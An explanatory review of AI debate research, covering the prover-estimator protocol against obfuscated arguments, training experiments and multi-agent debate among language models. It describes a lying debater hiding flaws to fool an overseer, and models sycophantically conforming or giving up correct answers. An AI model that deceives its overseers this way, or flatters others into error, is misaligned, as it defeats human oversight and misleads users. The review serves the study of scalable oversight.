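In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a debate protocol in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw in a false argument. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses the subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got most wrong, and they repeat the process on it. In earlier recursive debates, the opponent chose which subclaim to challenge.

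Bob pays Alice according to the rules below. Here *d* is the number of rounds of splitting, and *ρ* (rho) sets how delicate Alice's arguments may be. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice says Bob's current probability *p* is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. When a payment is negative, Alice pays Bob.

| Stage | Moves | Bob's payment to Alice |
|---|---|---|
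| Opening | Alice answers yes or no. Bob gives the probability *p* of yes. A random draw comes out yes with probability *p*. | 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) if the draw matches Alice's answer |
| Round *k*, from *d* down to 1 | Alice chooses *s* and splits the current claim. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from those probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and so gives a result for the claim. | *s* × (result − *p*) / *ρ*^*k* |
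| End | Alice chooses *s* for the last subclaim, and the judge rules on it. | *s* × (ruling − *p*) |

The middle payments test whether Bob is consistent. If he says a claim is 20% likely but gives its parts probabilities that imply it is 80% likely, Alice can say "too low" and collect the difference. The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round, so a lie costs Bob more when it is exposed than it earned him earlier.

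The 1,000-step argument shows how this works. Suppose *ρ* is 4 and there is one round of splitting. Alice falsely says that the conclusion is true. Bob gives it a probability of zero, so she earns nothing at the opening. She says that zero is too low and lists her 1,000 steps. Bob replies that exactly one is false but he has no idea which, so he gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. His probabilities are consistent, so she again earns nothing. She picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge finds the step true and she gains 0.001. In the remaining case, she loses 0.999. Her average gain is therefore zero, without Bob having to find the false step.

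Now suppose all 1,000 steps are true and Bob plays the same way. The judge confirms whichever step Alice picks, but Alice gains only 0.001. She would have earned 1/16, or 0.0625, if Bob had honestly agreed with her. By expressing a tiny doubt about every step, Bob has reduced the reward for an honest argument almost to the reward for a false one.

Bob cannot do this to an argument that rests on plenty of evidence. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that most studies of a drug find it effective, and that 60 of the 90 studies do. To deny this consistently, Bob has to say that 15 of the 60 are wrong, so he can give each only a 75% probability of being right. Alice picks any one of them, the judge confirms it, and she gains 0.25, while Bob loses four times as much as he would have by being honest.

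Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* probability of being wrong. For the drug studies *ρ* is 4, since an error probability of 1/4 in each supporting study can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. For the 1,000-step argument *ρ* is 1,000. Setting *ρ* to 1,000 in the payment rules would allow the honest version, but the opening reward, which separates a truthful Alice from a lying one, would be one part in a million. Training would need a huge number of debates to detect it.

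Bob defends against a liar by giving probabilities that are computationally indistinguishable from the truth. This means that no test Alice can run gives noticeably different results, on average over many questions, for answers drawn from his probabilities than for the correct answers. If Alice doesn't know which of the 1,000 steps is false, Bob can give every step a 99.9% probability of being true and pass every test she can run. If she knew that the error was among the last 100 steps, she could gain by challenging the first 900, so Bob would have to give those 900 a probability of 100% and the last 100 a probability of 99%. He therefore needs to know only as much as Alice does about where the error is.

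The theorem's soundness result covers a prover, Alice, who may be lying. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to about her share of correct answers divided by *ρ*^(*d*+1), whether or not her arguments are stable. Under the completeness result, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a *ρ*-stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any opponent. Together, these results imply that Alice does best by answering almost all questions correctly, if stable arguments are available to her and Bob always responds well to her current strategy.

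The soundness result is less practical than it sounds, for several reasons. The proof builds Bob's reply by starting from equal probabilities and repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could detect a difference from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. Their proof therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it does not show that training will find one. The proof also lets Bob consult Alice's strategy at every step, so it does not cover a prover with knowledge that the estimator cannot use. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so a long argument would need many small splits instead of the single large one in the example.

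The proof published in 2025 also contained an error. Its definition of stability used the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and joined the original three authors on the July 2026 version.

### Whether this answers the original worry

In an online discussion after the 2025 release, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Another participant asked why a proof that liars cannot benefit from lying was not a significant advance. Barnes replied that a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty had always been telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved the physics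 examples from 2020.

The two 1,000-step cases support her. With *ρ* at 4, the true argument and the false one both earn Alice almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable, and describe rejecting both as erring on the side of safety. Failing to confirm a correct answer is much less dangerous for an overseer than accepting a false one. But in training, a prover that earns nothing for correct but unstable arguments has no reason to produce them, so the overseer gets no help with questions that need them.

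How much this objection matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility that software could check mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the proof, while debate handles conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence. Some questions fit neither category. A participant in the 2025 discussion proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. The debaters would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent pieces of evidence for that.

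Barnes still hoped for a protocol that could use the debaters' understanding. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly recognise a false lemma in a proof about the primality test, but no comparable concepts for locating the factors. If a judge could learn whether the debaters had such concepts for the problem at hand, the judge could trust some long and delicate arguments.

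Li and colleagues' sensitive debate protocol keeps the same class of stable arguments but drops the probabilities and graduated rewards. Alice loses at once if her conclusion is more sensitive to errors in her subclaims than *ρ* allows. For instance, if she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can object without reading any of the papers. If her conclusion is stable enough, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

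If Alice's original answer is false, each round has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of selecting another false claim, so she loses with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* at 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 293 repetitions would catch her 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking them all would take about 970,000 judgements. The guarantee also holds for each individual question. In prover-estimator debate, a false answer may do well on some questions as long as false answers do badly on average.

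Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns the judge's opinions only by asking for them. For the 1,000-step argument, a checker that is right 99% of the time must ask about at least 980 steps. The result proves the 2020 objection, but only under the assumption that Bob and the judge act as a single checker who knows nothing about a step until the judge has ruled on it. A real debater would already know something about the subject. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might offer a way past the limit, but they do not have a protocol that uses it.

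### A training test

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), presented at a summer symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reports an attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension problems about passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as the same Llama model with one billion parameters, and the researchers repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion. Larger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and ruled on the final subclaims by majority vote.

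The researchers trained the estimator in each of up to 100 iterations to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth. An estimator that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. As recommended in the theory, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning only once every five iterations so that the estimator could adapt to it. Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative.

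| Requirement of the theory | What Guan and Hou measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Brier score | Large swings, no consistent improvement |
| The prover splits claims in a stable way | Whether subclaims bear on the claim above them | Subclaims drifted off the subject |
| Each model responds well to the other | Prover's reward and its change from the original model | Reward near or below zero, almost no change |
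| The judge's rulings are reliable | Agreement between repeated rulings | Noisy rewards, weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the final subclaim was not directly connected to the one before it. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the passage.

Guan and Hou's experiment does not establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. All of their models were small, their debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. Their claim that provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses is also hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed during training.

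As Guan and Hou say, their experiment does not count against the theorem, because it never met the theorem's conditions. It also did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, because it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The result is better evidence against the assumption that ordinary reinforcement learning will find the equilibrium once the rewards are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that developers could recognise failed training because the prover's average reward would stay below a known threshold. Guan and Hou's rewards only approximated the ones in that argument, but a prover that mostly lost would have been a warning of this kind.

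## The case that models correct one another by discussion

Multi-agent debate usually has no judge, so the models have to find the errors themselves. The case for it is that copies of a model often make different mistakes, and that a model that reads another's working can often tell which of them is wrong. Du and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a procedure that many later systems follow.

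### The 2023 experiments

The main experiments used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of ChatGPT. As in the lease example, each copy answered alone and then revised its answer after seeing the others' answers, which it was told to treat as additional information. Du and colleagues ran two rounds. In their worked examples, they count the independent answers as the first round. If the main experiments counted rounds the same way, the three copies gave six answers per question.

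In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answered 595 gems in total. Another subtracted the 35 in the wrong place and answered 225. Given the correct solution, it used the correct count of 140 rubies but still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. It reached 595 only after another round.

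The table compares debate with a single answer, a majority vote and reflection, in which one copy of the model criticises and revises its own answer. The figures are percentages, except for the quality of chess moves, which a chess engine scored by the advantage each move gave.

| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
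| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Quality of chess moves | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | not reported | 73.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU exam questions) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not reported | 71.1 |
| Legality of chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | not reported | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but the arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU tests had only 100 questions each, so most of the scores have a standard error of about four points. In arithmetic, the gain of almost 15 points over a single answer is well beyond that, while the eight-point gain on GSM8K could partly be luck.

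The biography score has a different weakness. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of true facts and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each fact, and the researchers ignored the uncertain cases. A model could therefore improve its score either by getting a doubtful fact right or by leaving it out. The score also missed any invented claim that had no counterpart on the list.

These results are for models from 2023. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* that a small model, Pangu-7B, solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems alone, without writing out extended reasoning first. Three copies of ChatGPT reached only 85% by debating, so current models have much less to gain from debate on such problems.

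### Why reading another answer might help

Du and colleagues noticed that copies of the model tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain. A copy asked how confident it was claimed high confidence every time, so asking did not reveal the uncertainty. When all the copies agreed from the start, it was very hard to persuade one to change its answer. When they disagreed, they quickly moved to a shared answer that was more often correct. In the biographies, they tended to drop facts they disagreed on.

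Discussion sometimes produced a correct answer that no model had given at first, so models did not improve only by adopting a better answer from another. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT correctly counted 40 minutes before the restart but then allowed time for only the remaining 120 GB, and answered 120 minutes. Bard, a Google model, noted that the whole file takes 100 minutes but gave that as the total. After reading Bard's working, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 to get the correct answer, 160 minutes. In a small trial with 20 GSM8K problems, Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two together solved 17.

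*Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis (Pecher, 2026), draws on the theory that people reason best when they have to defend their views and criticise those of others. About 90% of people fail one well-known logic puzzle when working alone, but small groups solve it 70 to 80% of the time if at least one member has the right idea. Psychologists attribute this to the exchange of arguments rather than the mere presence of other people. Pecher argues that language models can benefit in the same way if the participants differ enough, and that earlier work had mixed results because it used groups of similar models that cooperate too readily.

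Discussion can also do harm, because a model may give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Du and colleagues found that the debating copies of a model agreed with one another rather easily, and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. When a prompt encouraged each copy to rely more on its own answer, the debates ran longer and the final answers improved. The copies still sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently said it was correct.

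Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the condition for a net gain as a formula. In their theory, a model gives each possible answer a weight, and *p* is the correct answer's share of the total weight *S*. When the model reads *n* answers, including its own, it adds a weight *w* to an answer each time that answer appears. It also distributes a further weight *m* according to its own assessment of the arguments, which they call private critique. If the answers it reads are correct as often as its own, the expected change in *p* is

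*δ* / (*S* + *m* + *wn*),

where *δ* (delta) is the weight that private critique is expected to give the correct answer, minus *mp*. Suppose that *S* = 10, *p* = 0.4, *m* = 2, *w* = 1 and *n* = 5. If the critique gives the correct answer a weight of 1.2 on average, *δ* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and *p* rises by 0.4/17, from 40% to about 42.4%. If the critique gives it only 0.8, *δ* is zero and discussion brings no expected gain, which is the result Choi and colleagues had proved for debate without private critique. The total weight also grows each round, so the same *δ* has less effect later on.

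The formula suggests improving a debate by making the answers more varied, so that the models can learn more from them, or by making the models better at judging answers. It does not show that real models assess arguments well enough for *δ* to be positive.

### Design choices

Motger and colleagues classify debates by who participates, how the participants interact and how they reach agreement. Of 151 debate designs in their survey, 81.5% used copies of a single model, 72.2% let all participants read one another's answers and 86.1% passed answers on word for word. They attribute this uniformity to convention rather than to systematic comparison. Four alternative designs show what difference each choice can make.

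**Assigned disagreement.** One way to get varied answers is to tell a model to disagree. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* proposed this because a model that reflects on its own answer tends to stick to it, even when it is wrong. For example, a circle that rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius turns four times, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. A model that checked its own work confirmed the obvious but wrong answer of three, while a second model, instructed to disagree, pointed out the extra turn. On 200 such counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with an assigned opponent. In the paper's translation tests, moderate disagreement worked best, and an instruction to disagree on every point lowered the quality.

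Li and colleagues got the opposite result with Pangu-7B in 2026. They compared peer discussion with assigned opposition on difficult arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the model's extended reasoning mode off.

| Procedure | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
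| Single answer | 61.7 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| Reflection | 67.8 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Peer discussion | 62.1 | 90.3 | 85.4 |
| Assigned opposition | 48.4 | 82.5 | 78.7 |

The choice of questions may explain the conflict. GPT-3.5 got three-quarters of the counter-intuitive questions wrong, so an opponent told to disagree was usually attacking a mistake. Pangu-7B answered most of its questions correctly, so the opponent usually had to argue against a correct answer. If this explanation is right, assigned disagreement suits questions that the model is likely to get wrong at first, but a user often cannot tell which those are.

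The same results show that peer discussion helped on all three tasks, but reflection helped more and, on the science questions, used far fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. Some debates on those questions used about 70,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested only one main model, which was unusually good at revising answers, so reflection may work less well with others.

**Discussion among different models.** Copies of one model share training data and therefore make many of the same mistakes. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) instead had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss each question. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence level, then read the others' and revised its own. Where possible, the prompt also included human explanations that had led one of the other models to correct a mistake, as examples of how to persuade it. The final vote weighted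 each model's answer by its confidence, adjusted for overconfidence.

On questions about dates, this group, which included Bard and Claude 2, beat the best earlier form of multi-agent debate by 11.4%, even though no human explanations were available for that task. But the earlier methods used only copies of ChatGPT, so the gain could come from the abilities of Bard and Claude 2 as well as from the discussion. Motger and colleagues note this difficulty for mixed groups in general. Chen and colleagues also tested mostly on samples of 100 questions.

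**Sparse communication.** If five models all read one another's answers, each round involves 20 transfers. If they are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours' answers, it involves ten. Fewer transfers help because full solutions are long. With seven copies, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the responses to fit the debate into the model's input limit, which cut some of them off. Motger and colleagues report that an earlier study found sparse communication could maintain or even improve performance with much less computation. *Learning from Self-Debate* reports mixed results for models with no training in debate. Sparse communication raised the average score after discussion from 52.9% to 53.5% for a model with four billion parameters, but lowered it from 33.6% to 31.3% for one with three billion.

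**Stopping rules.** The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues found little benefit beyond four rounds in arithmetic. In *ReConcile*, discussion ends as soon as all the models agree, or after three rounds if they do not. This saves effort on easy questions but ends the discussion immediately if every model makes the same mistake. In the system with an assigned opponent, the judge decides when to stop. One round was usually enough for a translation, and forcing the debate to continue made the results worse.

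### Training models to use other answers

Most reasoning models learn to solve problems alone. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training favours the attempts that were correct. Nothing in this process requires the model to compare its solution with someone else's. Liu and colleagues added that step, with the aim of improving private critique, in a method they call Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning:

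1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. Each earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if not. Training skips problems on which all eight earn the same reward.
2. The researchers select two of the solutions. In the more successful version, these give the most common answer and the second most common. Their order is random, so the model cannot learn simply to prefer whichever comes first.
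3. The model reads both solutions and writes new ones, which earn rewards in the same way. The two larger models wrote eight new solutions and the smallest wrote four.
4. Training updates the model on both the original and the new solutions.

Only one model needs training, and it can then work alone or debate copies of itself. Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen models on four sets of competition and other advanced mathematics problems: MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Five copies of a model answered each problem, then each copy revised its answer once after reading the other four. The table gives the average accuracy across the four sets.

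| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alone | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Alone | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | With self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Alone | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | With self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, discussion barely changed the two larger models' scores, and slightly lowered the largest model's. After self-debate training, it raised the largest model's score by 4.9 points. This is good evidence that models can learn to benefit from discussion, and that being good at solving problems alone does not guarantee that they will.

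The gain varied a lot between tests. For the largest model, it was 8.0 points on AMC 2023, 6.6 on AIME 2025 and 4.6 on AIME 2024, but only 0.2 on MATH500. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 4.6 points is between one and two extra problems per run, although the scores are averages over five runs. Self-debate training also made the largest model better at working alone, raising its average accuracy on a single attempt from 52.7% to 56.3%. Some of that improvement may come from extra practice, since the model wrote up to twice as many solutions to each training problem. Extra practice is a less convincing explanation for the trained model's further improvement when its copies talked to one another.

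The training also needs problems whose answers a program can check, and the tests covered only mathematics. Whether the skill carries over to questions of fact or open-ended arguments remains unknown.

The improvement from 56.7% to 61.6% also required ten solutions per problem instead of five, and a model had to read five full solutions before each revision. Without discussion, the same model reached 65.0% by voting among 32 answers per problem on three of the tests and four on MATH500.

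## The objection that voting explains the gains

In 2025 Choi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of discussion and voting in multi-agent debate. They concluded that voting accounts for most of the gain over a single answer, and they described a mathematical model in which discussion brings no expected improvement.

### Why counting answers gains nothing on average

In the model that Liu and colleagues later extended with private critique, a copy with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one answers correctly with a probability of 3/5. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The copy draws one set and then picks an answer with those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Each answer that it reads after a round, including its own, adds 1 to that answer's weight.

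Suppose four such copies read one another's answers. On average 2.4 of the four answers are right, so a copy's expected belief in the correct answer after the round is

(3 + 2.4) / (5 + 4) = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. A single debate can still move a long way. If all four answers are right, each copy's belief rises to 7/9, or about 78%, and if none is right it falls to 3/9, or 33%. On average the rises and falls cancel out. Choi and colleagues proved that this happens in every round, which makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

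The proof's symmetry condition requires a copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. Three copies in a line, each reading only itself and its neighbours, may not. If each starts with weights of 1 and 1 and only the copy at one end answers correctly, the beliefs along the line become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle copy reads all three, but its belief of 0.4 differs from their average of about 0.38. Using different models can also break the condition. However, if they all read one another and have the same total weight, the group's overall belief still stays constant on average, so mixing models is not enough to avoid the result.

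Voting improves on the individual copies. With two possible answers, five independent copies that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues proved that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of copies grows, provided the correct answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well below half. By the same reasoning, more votes make an error more likely if the most likely answer is wrong.

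The martingale theorem describes each copy's belief, but its assumptions also determine how accurate a vote taken after discussion will be. Suppose each of the five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, votes, reads all five answers and votes again. If *c* of the answers were right, each copy now gives the correct answer with a probability of (3 + *c*)/10. Averaged over every possible *c*, the second vote is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than the first. This is because the copies have all read the same five answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

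The theorem assumes that copies only count answers. A sound proof and an obvious blunder each add 1 to the weight of the answer they support, so the exchange does not favour the correct answer. If real models can tell good arguments from bad ones, the theorem does not apply to them.

### The evidence for voting

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of 100 to 300 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one copy alone, for a vote after two rounds in which each copy read the others' answers, and for a majority vote with no discussion.

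| Task | Qwen: alone | Qwen: discussion | Qwen: vote only | Llama: alone | Llama: discussion | Llama: vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
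| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the reply people preferred | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote beat discussion by about three points on average with both models, although it used only five answers per question to discussion's fifteen. Longer discussions did worse, averaging 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds. Results with GPT-4 were similar on four of the tasks, where three copies scored within about one point of a plain vote after one round of discussion.

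For Qwen, however, voting's whole lead comes from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tasks, discussion did as well or slightly better, usually by a few questions. The Llama results support the objection more broadly, since voting scored higher on five of the seven tasks.

Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of the individual answers over five rounds, which should stay level if belief is a martingale. It mostly did, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. After the first exchange, which the paper calls round 1, Qwen's accuracy in arithmetic was 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for a copy working alone. A fall that large suggests that discussion harmed accuracy in arithmetic, which the theorem does not predict either.

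Some of the conflict with earlier results may come from how software extracts the final answer from a model's response. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 experiments, Qwen scored 67.0% on GSM8K with a plain vote and 75.3% after discussion. When they told each copy of the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, it scored 94.0% with the vote and 88.7% after discussion. The older method had missed many correct answers, so debate may have appeared better partly because the software could find its answers more easily.

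If discussion gains nothing on average, one remedy is to protect correct answers. When Choi and colleagues let copies of Qwen keep any correct answer, the average after five rounds reached 82.9%, but this requires knowing which answers are correct. They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to discussion but was still slightly below the 76.9% for voting alone.

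### Confidence and diversity

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made confident answers count for more. Each copy scores its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and in their theory the score determines how much weight the answer adds. For example, a copy might start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. If three of five answers are right, and right answers add 0.8 each while wrong ones add 0.5, its belief rises to (3 + 2.4)/(5 + 3.4), or 64.3%. Equal counting would leave it at 60%. Zhu and colleagues proved that belief in the correct answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

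Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, high confidence in them and low confidence in wrong ones. The researchers used the same two models as Choi and colleagues. Without any change to the starting answers, debate with confidence scores beat a majority vote on all six benchmarks for Qwen, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and on five of the six for Llama, by up to 6.2 points.

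These gains combine the effects of confidence and extra training, since the vote appears to come from the original models. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained a version without the reward for accurate confidence. When both versions started from a varied set of answers, the reward added an average of about 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that confidence itself helps.

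To get the varied set, the researchers sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing them to include as many distinct answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Final accuracy improved much less. On the full set of MMLU exam questions, the varied start without confidence training scored 2.1 points below a majority vote for Qwen and 2.4 points below for Llama.

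Choosing for variety can remove correct answers as well as add them. If seven of the ten answers are correct and the three wrong ones differ from one another, the selection keeps all three wrong answers and only two correct ones. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that a debate with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to succeed, which is doubtful in a case like this.

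### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two requirements for beating a majority vote. Some model must propose the correct answer, and the discussion must then lead the group to choose it. They define recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which the majority vote is wrong but at least one model has the correct answer. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and at least one model has the correct answer on 12 of the other 30, so the recoverable headroom is 12%. If discussion corrects 6 of those 12, finds the correct answer to 1 of the remaining 18 and turns 4 of the 70 right answers into wrong ones, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 questions.

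To recover an outvoted answer, the models have to weigh arguments by merit as well as number. Zhao and colleagues represent this by adding extra weight for verification to the counting model. As in Liu and colleagues' formula, there is a gain only if the correct answer's share of the extra weight is larger than its existing share of belief.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether real models meet this condition. They took saved debates in which some starting answers were right and others wrong, kept those answers fixed and changed only what a model read next. In one test, they removed every mention of an answer from a correct argument and an incorrect one of the same length. On science questions and general exam questions, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B favoured the correct answer more after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one. A model that only counted answers would have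 responded equally to both, because neither text named an answer.

In another test, three messages supporting the correct answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence of verification, because three messages supporting a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive.

The researchers also checked whether the gain came from discussion or from their final decision step, in which a model could judge the answers after a vote. The same step gave 76.5% accuracy on the starting answers and 78.5% after three rounds of discussion, so discussion added about two points in these trials. But when OLMo answered problems from MATH500, all four groups of models tested finished below their initial vote, even though they had correct answers to recover.

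Zhao and colleagues tried to increase the supply of correct answers by making small random changes to one model's parameters and selecting four variants that complemented one another. In five repeated runs, a selection method that needed no answer key beat ordinary debate by 1.1 points for Qwen and 1.0 for OLMo. The 95% interval for OLMo ran from 0.02 to 1.90, so its gain could be close to zero.

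*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the martingale theorem with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote if at least one starting answer is correct. Hu and colleagues assume that each response depends on an underlying idea, such as the right way to read a problem, and that models can infer this idea from one another's responses. They prove that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when the current responses include a correct one.

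That result is compatible with the martingale. In the four-copy example, average belief after the round is 60.7% if at least one answer is right and 33.3% if none is, and the overall average is still 60%. The two theories differ on whether discussion can beat the vote. To show that it can, Hu and colleagues need further assumptions about how models learn from a correct response.

### How discussion loses correct answers

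A language model shows conformity when it moves towards the majority's answer, and sycophancy when it agrees with another party regardless of the merits. The counting model produces conformity without flattery. For example, four wrong starting answers cut each copy's chance of being right from 60% to 33%. The total weight grows with every round, so such a start becomes harder to undo.

In results from Zhao and colleagues, discussion made the vote more accurate but also eliminated many correct answers. Before discussion, at least one of four Qwen variants had the correct answer on 84.0% of the questions in a set of 300 exam questions, and the vote was correct on 72.3%. After five rounds, the vote was correct on 76.3%. The share of questions on which at least one model had the correct answer fell to the same 76.3%, which means that discussion eliminated every correct answer on at least 23 questions.

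Zhu and colleagues cite Wynn and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) for the finding that debate can do worse than a majority vote, especially over several rounds. Wu and colleagues argue that models struggle to recognise and ignore poor contributions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which models gave up correct answers when a debate partner challenged them with invalid arguments.

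Qian's own experiment suggests that recent models may agree in words without changing their position. Groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions with fixed answer options. Qian told the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile at each turn. The models reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in 9.5 to 19.3% of hostile ones. In every group, their final choice matched their first in more than 92% of comparisons.

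The questions were about opinions, so the experiment cannot show whether a model with a correct answer would have kept it, and keeping an answer does not help a model that is wrong. The experiment does show that friendly agreement in a transcript is poor evidence that one model has persuaded another.

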